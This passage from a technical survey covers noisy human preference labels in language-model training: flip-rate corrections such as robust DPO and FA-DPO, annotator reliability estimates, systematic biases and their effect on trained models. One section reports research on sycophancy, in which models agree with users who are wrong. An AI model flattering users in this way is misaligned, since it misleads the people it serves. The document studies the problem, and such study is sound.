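In the earlier example, the losses were 0.31 for choosing A and 1.31 for choosing B. Suppose the unflipped label is A and the flip rate is 25 percent. The ordinary loss then averages 0.75 × 0.31 + 0.25 × 1.31 = 0.56, which is too high. The corrected loss is −0.19 when the label is A and 1.81 when it is B, and its average is

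0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31.

The correction removes the bias but makes each label's contribution more variable, because the two possible values are now 2 apart instead of 1.

The formula comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which presents it for yes/no classification in general. That version allows different flip rates for true yeses and true noes, like the two-coin model. Its denominator is 1 minus the sum of the two flip rates, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is zero for an annotator who answers without looking at the item, so no correction can recover any information from her labels.

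*Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* lists this approach, also known as backward correction, alongside forward correction, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to account for flips. Christiano and colleagues use forward correction when they assume that 10 percent of answers are random, because this replaces the predicted probability p with 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).

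Eleven years later, Nagarajan Natarajan and two colleagues applied the backward correction to language models in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model is to write it than before this training, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the scores of the two responses being compared.

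Their method, robust DPO, puts the DPO loss into the formula above. It assumes that annotators choose according to Bradley-Terry and that something then flips their choices at a constant rate. The "clean" labels it recovers therefore still contain the mistakes that annotators make on close pairs under Bradley-Terry.

An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the same two losses, giving (1 − e)L(y) + eL(−y). This makes the model less confident, whereas robust DPO makes it more confident. Suppose annotators would prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, but 20 percent of their choices get flipped. The share of labels for A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. With plenty of labels for pairs like this one, plain DPO learns a 68 percent preference for A, conservative DPO 61 percent and robust DPO 80 percent. All three rank A first. With enough labels, flips at a constant rate below 50 percent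 shrink the gap between two outputs but don't reverse their order.

Flips also increase the number of labels needed. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of language model, that the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to

1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. To keep this bound the same, a project needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10 percent, 4 times at 25 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. The quantity (1 − 2e)² is the same one that determined how fast a one-coin crowd's error falls.

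### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The proofs assume that the developer knows e. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, as Natarajan and colleagues did. In the example where the true preference is 80 percent and the true flip rate is 20 percent, the corrected loss gives these results for different assumed rates:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference for A | Learned gap in score |
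|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 20% (correct) | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 40% | none | grows without limit |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves part of the bias in place, but assuming too high a rate is worse. At an assumed rate of 40 percent, the formula predicts that at most 60 percent of labels favour A, but 68 percent do. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens.

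A similar problem can arise even with the correct rate if the model is flexible enough to memorise individual labels. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. The corrected Bradley-Terry loss equals the ordinary loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the score gap in favour of the labelled choice, so widening the gap always reduces the corrected loss. The guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the loss or the scores are bounded.

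A constant correction also fails when flip rates vary between pairs, even if it uses the right average. Suppose that annotators would again prefer the better output 80 percent of the time without flips, and that half the pairs have no flips while the other half have a flip rate of 40 percent, for an average of 20 percent. On the pairs without flips, the correction turns 80 percent into 100 percent, which implies an infinite gap. On the others, it gives 60 percent. The model therefore learns very different gaps for equally strong preferences.

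Some kinds of pair may have flip rates above one half. If 80 percent of labels would favour the better output without flips, a flip rate of 70 percent reduces that share to 38 percent. A correction that assumes a flip rate of 20 percent then lowers the estimate to 30 percent, so the model assigns an even higher probability to the wrong order.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate, εᵢ, in a method called FA-DPO. The probability of the observed label is

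(1 − εᵢ)p + εᵢ(1 − p),

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability of that label before any flip. With εᵢ fixed at 5 percent for every pair, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues instead predict εᵢ from features of the two responses: their length, how improbable the language model finds them, and the scores that it gives them. They alternate between updating this prediction and training the language model.

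The researchers tested the method by flipping some of the labels in preference datasets. The table shows the percentage of unaltered test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked correctly after training on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
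| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, robust DPO did worse than guessing, while FA-DPO lost hardly any accuracy. This happened because the researchers calculated a flip probability for each pair from its features and flipped the label whenever that probability was above 0.8. The errors were therefore systematic, with a pair's features fully determining whether its label was wrong. A constant correction cannot represent this pattern, but a method that predicts flips from features can learn which labels to reverse.

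The test favors FA-DPO, which predicts flips with the same kind of formula that generated them. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the method only the lengths of the responses, but real annotators' mistakes may not follow any of these features. The results with no added flips are a fairer comparison. There, FA-DPO ranked 2.3 percentage points more pairs correctly than the next-best method, but its responses were no better than plain DPO's, beating the starting model's 66.9 percent of the time against 67.0 percent for plain DPO. An AI model judged the responses, and UltraFeedback's labels also come from an AI model, so these results are weak evidence about human error.

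FA-DPO also has a mirror-image solution, because replacing p with 1 − p and εᵢ with 1 − εᵢ leaves the probability of every label unchanged. If annotators nearly always choose the longer response when the lengths differ greatly, the labels alone cannot show whether longer responses are better or annotators are usually wrong about such pairs. Xu and colleagues rely on what the language model learns early in training to choose between these explanations. They fit the flip rates in a warm-up phase before alternating between the two models, and their convergence proof assumes that the preference predictions are already accurate. In one test with 20 percent of labels flipped, skipping the warm-up reduced accuracy from 98.6 to 85.0 percent.

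A project can also ask annotators how sure they are. Many now record whether a response is "slightly better" or "significantly better". One common method, described in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), replaces the label with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. This gives the same loss as conservative DPO with flip rates of 5 to 35 percent, but developers pick the rates by hand.

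Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the meaning of the grades from the data. In their model, the annotator's grade depends on which two thresholds a noisy version of the quality gap falls between. They fit the thresholds and the scores together. On new pairs, the model's prediction was within one grade of the annotator's about 85 percent of the time. Their method uses the grades more consistently, but it still assumes that an annotator who says "significantly better" has seen a real difference in quality.

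### Dawid-Skene estimates on preference data

When several people have labelled the same pairs, EM can be used to estimate each person's reliability, as with other crowdsourced labels. Huang and colleagues did this for judgements of which response was more helpful in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 pairs and six sets of labels.

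Huang and colleagues allowed three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Dawid and Skene's model gives each annotator a three-by-three table of probabilities, showing how often she gives each label for each true answer. Huang and colleagues define her reliability as the average of her three probabilities of giving the correct label. Mean reliability was 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2.

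Both figures measure reliability across three labels, not accuracy on a yes/no question. Someone who guesses among three labels has a reliability of one third, so 0.646 is about 47 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The equivalent accuracy on a yes/no question would be 0.73. The average also gives ties the same weight as clear preferences. An annotator who is right 85 percent of the time when one response is better, but recognises only 24 percent of ties, has a reliability of 0.65.

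The HelpSteer2 estimates need more caution, because the dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every pair as coming from one annotator, the second as coming from another, and so on. These positions had reliabilities between 0.479 and 0.699 and differed in their patterns of scores, so the order of the labels does not seem to be random. But each position may combine labels from several people. On MultiPref, where the identities are known, most annotators had reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, and the researchers attribute the lowest estimates to people who had labelled very few pairs.

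Ties made up 29 percent of the inferred answers on MultiPref and 32 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 12 percent on each under a simple vote. Huang and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the model detects ambiguous pairs. But the model has no other way to represent difficulty, so it may also be assigning ties to any pair on which people disagree, including hard pairs where one response is better.

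They left the tied pairs out of training and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. A pair with an even split still got half the maximum weight. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref. Each benchmark compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the first adjusts for length.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
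|---|---|---|
| DPO with a simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO after removing pairs that annotators were unsure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting for agreement, without Dawid-Skene | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene, without weighting | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the Dawid-Skene step, though some of that may be due to dropping nearly a third of the pairs rather than to estimating annotators' reliability. Removing the pairs that annotators had marked as uncertain gave about half of the improvement on Arena-Hard but little on AlpacaEval 2. The gains also varied between models. With a stronger Qwen model, the full method raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 50.8 to 52.0 percent but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

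### What published noise rates measure

Some papers report a single noise rate for a whole dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
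| SHP | people | 47.8% |

The noise rate is the share of samples that Cleanlab flagged. Cleanlab is a program that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags labels that look wrong. Nobody relabelled the flagged samples to find out how many were mistakes, so the rate measures disagreement between the labels and the classifier.

If 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF were independent errors, two annotators would agree on only 52 percent of pairs, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Agreement on preference data is usually 60 to 75 percent, according to Coste and colleagues.

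Part of the explanation may be that Pan and colleagues score one response at a time. Their 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF appear to be single responses, each labelled by whether it won its comparison. But a good response can lose to a better one. Suppose annotators never make mistakes and each pair is drawn at random from the same pool of responses. A response that is better than 60 percent of the pool then wins 60 percent of its comparisons. The best strategy for a classifier given only one response is to predict a win if it is in the top half of the pool and a loss otherwise. Its predictions will still differ from 25 percent of the labels, even though all the labels are correct. Cleanlab does not flag every such disagreement, but a high rate could arise this way without any human error.

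This would also explain why the other three datasets have such low rates. Their labels come from ratings of individual responses, so a classifier given one response has all the information it needs.

Pan and colleagues treat the low rates as evidence that those three datasets are clean enough to serve as ground truth in their experiments. But a consistent bias among annotators lowers the estimated noise rate, because a classifier can learn it. If most annotators prefer the longer response regardless of quality, the classifier will learn that preference, and Cleanlab will flag the labels of the few who chose a better, shorter response.

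## Systematic errors in human feedback

Researchers need evidence from outside the table of labels to find a shared bias in feedback on AI outputs. Some researchers have checked annotators' answers themselves, and others have asked the same annotator the same question twice. Their results cast doubt on all five assumptions of the one-coin model, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

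### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made the style, for example, cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. About four crowd workers marked each output yes or no for several kinds of error, and the researchers took the most common answer. They also checked 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

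The table gives the percentage of outputs with a factual error and the percentage that misrepresented something in the request. It excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Style | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresented request: crowd | Misrepresented request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
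| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Even if every flag was correct, the crowd found at most about 21 percent of the factual errors in ordinary answers, 57 percent in cautious ones and 9 percent in assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so their percentages have standard errors of about 5 points. They also knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each output. Still, the crowd's shortfall was 22 points on assertive answers and 5 on cautious ones, a difference of about twice its standard error.

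The crowd missed about 80 percent of the incorrect answers but could have wrongly flagged at most about 5 percent of the correct ones, since it flagged only 4 percent of ordinary answers. A two-coin model can represent this asymmetry, and under it a single flag would be strong evidence of an error. But the model assumes that each annotator has the same sensitivity for all outputs, and here sensitivity depended on tone.

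Suppose that 20 percent of answers contain a factual error, and that an annotator notices it 40 percent of the time in a cautious answer but only 10 percent of the time in an assertive one. She wrongly flags 3 percent of correct answers in either tone. If half the answers are cautious and half assertive, her average sensitivity is 25 percent. A two-coin model applies that average to every answer, so when four such annotators find nothing wrong, it gives an 8 percent probability of an error. The correct probability is 4 percent for a cautious answer and 16 percent for an assertive one.

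Assumption 4 also fails on these items, because most annotators miss the error, so adding more annotators would not help. Kamar and colleagues' method for galaxies might help, because a project could measure the tone of each output and use some expert answers to learn how tone affects the labels.

Inattention does not seem to explain this bias. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in pairs where one response answered a different prompt, and annotators rated it lower more than 97 percent of the time. These pairs also revealed a second bias. A response to the wrong prompt is no more likely to contain false statements or contradict itself, but annotators marked it down for both. They had apparently decided that the response was bad and then found other faults in it. A project that asks several yes/no questions about one output therefore shouldn't treat an annotator's answers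 as independent evidence.

Asking for a single overall judgement doesn't avoid the problem. A separate group rated the quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and factual errors lowered their ratings much less than refusals did. That comparison used the crowd's own error labels, so it couldn't measure the effect of errors the crowd missed. In the experiment on tone, quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which influenced the other.

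The error rates are out of date because they come from models available in 2023. The effect of tone is a finding about readers, so it is less likely to have changed.

### Agreeable and persuasive wrong answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human preference labels encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which response the annotator had chosen.

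The predictions were right on 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but a small bias in the same direction across many pairs does not average out.

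This analysis shows only an association. Users are often right, so a response that agrees with them may also be the better one. The researchers could separate agreement from quality only by using GPT-4 to assess truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers made mistakes because they couldn't always tell a good argument from a convincing bad one. Flattery can't explain these mistakes, because the beliefs were presented as a user's, not the workers' own.

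The agreeable responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to select the best. The answer key is also less certain for the hard items. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true, so any true statement would tend to be ranked as hard. They acknowledge that some of the statements may be true. One of the harder "misconceptions", that the switch to daylight saving time leads to a spike in heart attacks, is at least debatable.

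Sharma and colleagues suggest collecting preferences from more people as one remedy. As with any majority vote, this works only on items where each person is more likely than not to choose the correct response.

Shapira and colleagues have analyzed mathematically when training on such labels amplifies sycophancy (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

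### Annotators who contradict themselves

Experts may disagree about whether something is harmful, which makes it harder to check annotators' answers against an expert's. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead compared each annotator's ratings with other ratings by the same person. They used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use scales that run to 100.

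Asking an annotator the same question twice can reveal random errors but not stable ones. An annotator who independently flips 25 percent of her labels each time will repeat her answer on 62.5 percent of items. One who always prefers the more confident response will repeat her answer every time, even when it is wrong.

In the PRISM dataset, researchers found 44 cases where someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, in which the person has no real opinion but answers anyway. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another,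 perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

The researchers attributed four of the remaining cases to careless reading and one to a real but unsettled opinion. These labels are their interpretations. They classified a large swing on a greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain it.

It is unclear how often annotators contradict themselves. In their main analysis of PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues find that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20 percent) are inconsistent, but a robustness check with the same cut-offs covers 43,933 pairs and finds 55 percent inconsistent. For PluriHarms, they count 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) as inconsistent, but by their own coding, about 106 of the 240 are cases where the annotator rightly gave the more harmful prompt a much higher rating.

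Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts made essentially the same request in different words, which makes them a better test:

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Find weaknesses in an app, for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
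| Learn where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Annotators were about equally inconsistent on the first two requests, but in different ways. For the security question, some people rated the first wording higher and others the second, and the differences almost cancelled out. More annotators would solve that problem. For the reactor question, the average rating fell by 15 points when the wording changed, and a larger group would show the same drop. That is a systematic error if the two prompts are equally harmful. One researcher judged that they are, but the first wording sounds more dangerous because it mentions ignoring alarms.

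### Does inconsistency favour permissive ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

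This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which does not require an annotator to contradict herself. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They calculated how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by how much the same number of her ratings would vary if drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict how similar her ratings will be.

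The measure can make permissive annotators look inconsistent when they are just drawing finer distinctions. Suppose there are five prompts about weapons and five about cooking. Ana rates every weapons prompt 90 and every cooking prompt 10, so her ratio is zero. Ben gives 90 to the two weapons prompts that ask for instructions and 10 to everything else, including three questions about the history of weapons. His ratio on the weapons prompts is 1.7, which is worse than random, even though he always follows a clear rule. Ben is also the more permissive of the two, with an average rating of 26 compared with Ana's 50.

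The effects of filtering are also smaller or less certain than they first appear. The 13.2-point gap is between the two halves of the crowd, so removing one half would change the overall average by only about half that much. In the detailed analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a rating above 50 as a yes. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It isn't clear how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts.

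The flips show that the verdict on some prompts depends on who is asked. Without an answer key, we cannot tell whether the filtered verdicts are more accurate.

### Testing for shared errors

Because tone affects how many errors annotators notice, their mistakes are correlated unless the noise model includes tone. In the earlier example, annotators noticed 40 percent of the errors in cautious answers and 10 percent in assertive ones. On answers that contain an error, this difference alone gives two annotators' mistakes a correlation of 0.12, the same as in the earlier crowd with misleading items.

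A direct test of independence needs many people to judge the same outputs. PluriHarms comes close, because nearly all its 100 annotators rated each prompt in the wording experiment. Treating ratings above 50 as yes would give an almost complete table of labels, on which a researcher could run Egami and Shin's four-annotator test. DICES, which has many safety ratings for each chatbot conversation, is another candidate. None of the studies in this section fits the one-coin or two-coin model to such ratings and checks whether independence holds. For preference labels, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote in September 2026 that nobody had directly measured the correlation between annotators.

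They propose a possible cause of shared errors. People who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a share f of labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state changes the probability of choosing such a response by δ, the average preference changes by

f × δ.

If a systematic error affects 20 percent of labels and changes the result for those labels by 15 percentage points, the overall result shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift, even if the annotators err independently. Any correlation between annotators would also reduce the effective number of votes.

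These numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no data on whether the effect exists. The evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to audit models for the predicted style, but say that tracing that style to the annotators' state would require records of individual annotators or controlled experiments.

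### Error or disagreement?

All the models treat a label that differs from the inferred answer as a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Diverging Preferences* using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets on which Huang and colleagues later estimated annotators' reliability. They excluded cases where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference, and found that annotators favoured different responses on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

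The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. These are some of them:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
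| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences in what people wanted. This changes how we should read Huang and colleagues' reliability estimates, because an annotator who prefers short answers will look unreliable in a crowd that prefers long ones. The familiar finding that annotators favour longer responses may hold on average, but individuals often disagree about length.

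Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied. More importantly, they studied only pairs on which people disagreed, and an error that a confident tone hides from everyone causes no disagreement. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Hosking and colleagues, because disagreements can be mostly about taste even when annotators miss most of the factual errors.

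A preference for confident or detailed answers is an error if the annotator is supposed to say which answer is more accurate, but not if she is supposed to say which she likes better. Many projects don't specify which judgment annotators should make. Coyne cites the example of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. OpenAI instructed annotators to make sure that its outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a phrase that doesn't specify whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like these may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

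OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Coyne calls this the extension model, because annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases. It satisfies assumption 5 by definition, since the true answer is whatever the designers would have said, and the designers can write gold questions to test for it. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, let the annotators for HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. When two of those annotators disagree, it may be that neither is mistaken.

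Annotators might also have the authority to decide, as representatives of the public. In that case a majority vote is a fair way to settle disputes, and it would be wrong to give people less weight because they often disagree with the rest, as a noise model does. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators share one standard of harm and 30 percent another, that the two standards conflict on a fifth of items, and that everyone applies their own standard correctly 90 percent of the time. Measured against the majority's standard, the smaller group has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The one-coin model would give its members less than half the weight of the others, although they are just as careful.

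If 60 percent of annotators answer yes, then 60 percent may firmly believe yes and 40 percent firmly believe no, or nobody may have a real opinion and each person may answer yes with a probability of 60 percent. A single set of votes can't distinguish these situations. Asking the same people again would help, because they would always repeat their answers in the first case but only 52 percent of the time in the second.

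Repeating an ambiguous question won't reveal that annotators interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, but interviewing them or asking a more specific question might reveal the difference. Disagreement that remains after people have understood the question, checked the facts and given the same answer twice is probably a difference of values.

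### Can a richer noise model absorb the errors?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a new approach is needed because different kinds of response need different treatment, which a single noise model cannot provide. They are answering the objection that researchers could extend existing models, which already have separate parameters for annotators and items, to account for the errors.

The objection depends first on whether a noise model can describe these errors at all. Mostly it can:

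| Kind of response | How a model could represent it | What the researcher would need |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A yes is equally likely whatever the true answer, so the label has zero weight | Repeated questions |
| Opinion formed on the spot | The chance of a yes depends on the wording | Several wordings of the same question |
| Careless reading | Some labels are random | Gold questions |
| Genuine difference of values | Each person or group has its own true answer | A reason for combining the answers |

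Ghafouri and colleagues argue that placing all four on a single noise scale loses the distinction between a label with no information and one whose meaning depends on the wording. That is a fair criticism of a model with one flip rate, but other models already make similar distinctions. MACE, for example, treats each label as either the true answer or spam.

Their other argument is that standard noise models are worst at handling errors biased towards permissive ratings. This applies better to Bradley-Terry and the one-coin model, which have no term for such a bias, than to the two-coin model, which was designed to represent one. The evidence that inconsistent annotators are too permissive is also weak.

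The objection also depends on a project having enough data to fit the richer model. Typical preference data has one label per pair, which isn't enough to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that this would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost. With 20 repeats, the share of repeated answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect someone who answers at random, but hardly enough to distinguish a flip rate of 25 percent from one of 15 percent. The repeats would also help fit a richer noise model, so the two sides are compatible on this point.

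The remaining premise is that each question has a true answer. Ghafouri and colleagues have the stronger case on this point. Adding parameters can describe how two groups differ, but it can't determine which group's standard a chatbot should follow, if either. The developer has to decide that before choosing a noise model.

Ghafouri and colleagues' remedy also has a gap, because annotators can be consistent without being accurate. An annotator who is fooled by every confident answer would pass every repetition test and could get more weight as a result. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators this way produces a better reward model.

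## What wrong noise assumptions do to trained models

A developer who trains a model on one label per item never counts votes, but training has a similar effect. The model learns how often annotators say yes to inputs of a given kind. Suppose that the chance of a true yes, given the input, is h, and that every label flips with the same probability e. A label is then yes if the true answer is yes and the label did not flip, or if the true answer is no and it did. The chance of a yes label is

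h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e = (1 − 2e)h + e.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives the distance from an even split:

(1 − 2e)(h − ½).

If e is below one half, the first factor is positive, so the chance of a yes label is on the same side of one half as h. For example, if h is 0.9 and the flip rate is 25 percent, 70 percent of labels are yes, and a model that answers yes whenever its estimate exceeds one half still gives the right answer. With enough labels, a flexible model makes the same decisions it would have made without the flips.

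The formula also holds when the flip rate varies from input to input, as long as it is applied to each input separately. Members of the earlier crowd are right 80 percent of the time on most items but only 30 percent of the time on the misleading tenth. On a misleading kind of input with h at 0.9, the flip rate is 0.7 and the chance of a yes label is −0.4 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.34, so the model learns to answer no. More data makes this wrong decision more certain. The chance that most labels are yes is about 5 percent with 25 labels on such inputs and below 1 in 1,000 with 101.

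A varying flip rate reverses a trained model's decision only where the rate exceeds one half. Pan and colleagues describe preference noise as dependent on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If the flip rate on those prompts rises from 20 to 45 percent, the labels become less informative but still favour the right answer.

The model also copies these mistakes only if it can recognise the misleading inputs. If nothing in the input distinguishes them, the model can learn only the average flip rate of 25 percent, so it gives the right answer on all the misleading inputs. A more capable model, or one with more informative inputs, may therefore copy annotators' mistakes more closely.

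Error rates that differ between true yeses and true noes have a milder effect than errors that reverse the ranking of outputs, which no change of cutoff can repair. The annotators in the earlier harm example had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, so an output with probability h of being harmful gets a yes label with probability 0.55h + 0.05. This exceeds one half only when h is above 0.82, so a model trained on their labels would miss many outputs that are probably harmful. It would still rank outputs in the right order, and moving its cutoff from 50 to 32.5 percent would correct every decision.

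### Shrinkage and misdirection

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found the same contrast in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their models solved mathematics problems, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. To update the model, training multiplies each answer's advantage by the change in parameters that would make that answer more likely, then sums the results over a batch of problems.

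If rewards of 0 or 1 flip independently with probability e, a reward r becomes (1 − 2e)r + e on average. The constant e is the same for every answer, so subtracting the average reward removes it. On average, each advantage, and therefore the whole update, is 1 − 2e times its original value. Flipping 30 percent of rewards at random reduces the expected update to 40 percent of its original size but doesn't change its direction.

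For errors of any kind, Wilson and colleagues split the update into two parts:

update = (1 − β) × correct update + E,

where E is at right angles to the correct update. They call β the shrinkage and E the misdirection. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, but misdirection changes what the model learns.

Independent flips do cause some misdirection in any one batch, because the errors do not cancel exactly. But they add up slowly. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions end about 10 steps from the start, while a hundred steps in the same direction end 100 away. The correct updates for different problems share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of problems and soon dwarfs the sum of unrelated errors. If the errors also share a direction, the ratio of misdirection to correct update approaches

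ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of problems with wrong labels, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of a single problem's error and correct update, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the correct updates, respectively, align across problems. The batch size does not appear in the formula, so larger batches cannot remove this misdirection.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and calculated the update that different rewards would produce. In one version, they flipped some rewards at random. In another, they flipped about the same share by applying one rule to every problem, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The table gives the cosine between each expected update and the correct one, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and negative for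 an update that points partly backwards.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These estimates are corrected for the noise from sampling problems, so they can slightly exceed 1. At 20 percent, the length rule turns the update 73 degrees away from the correct one. The random-flip estimate at 30 percent was too noisy for a confidence interval, but the interval at 20 percent was 0.97 to 1.06. The other four models showed the same contrast.

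Shared errors can do less damage than this. When Wilson and colleagues scored the answers with an existing reward model, its errors aligned across problems at least as strongly as the length rule's, yet the cosine was 0.98, a turn of about 11 degrees. A reward for length alone had a cosine of −0.42.

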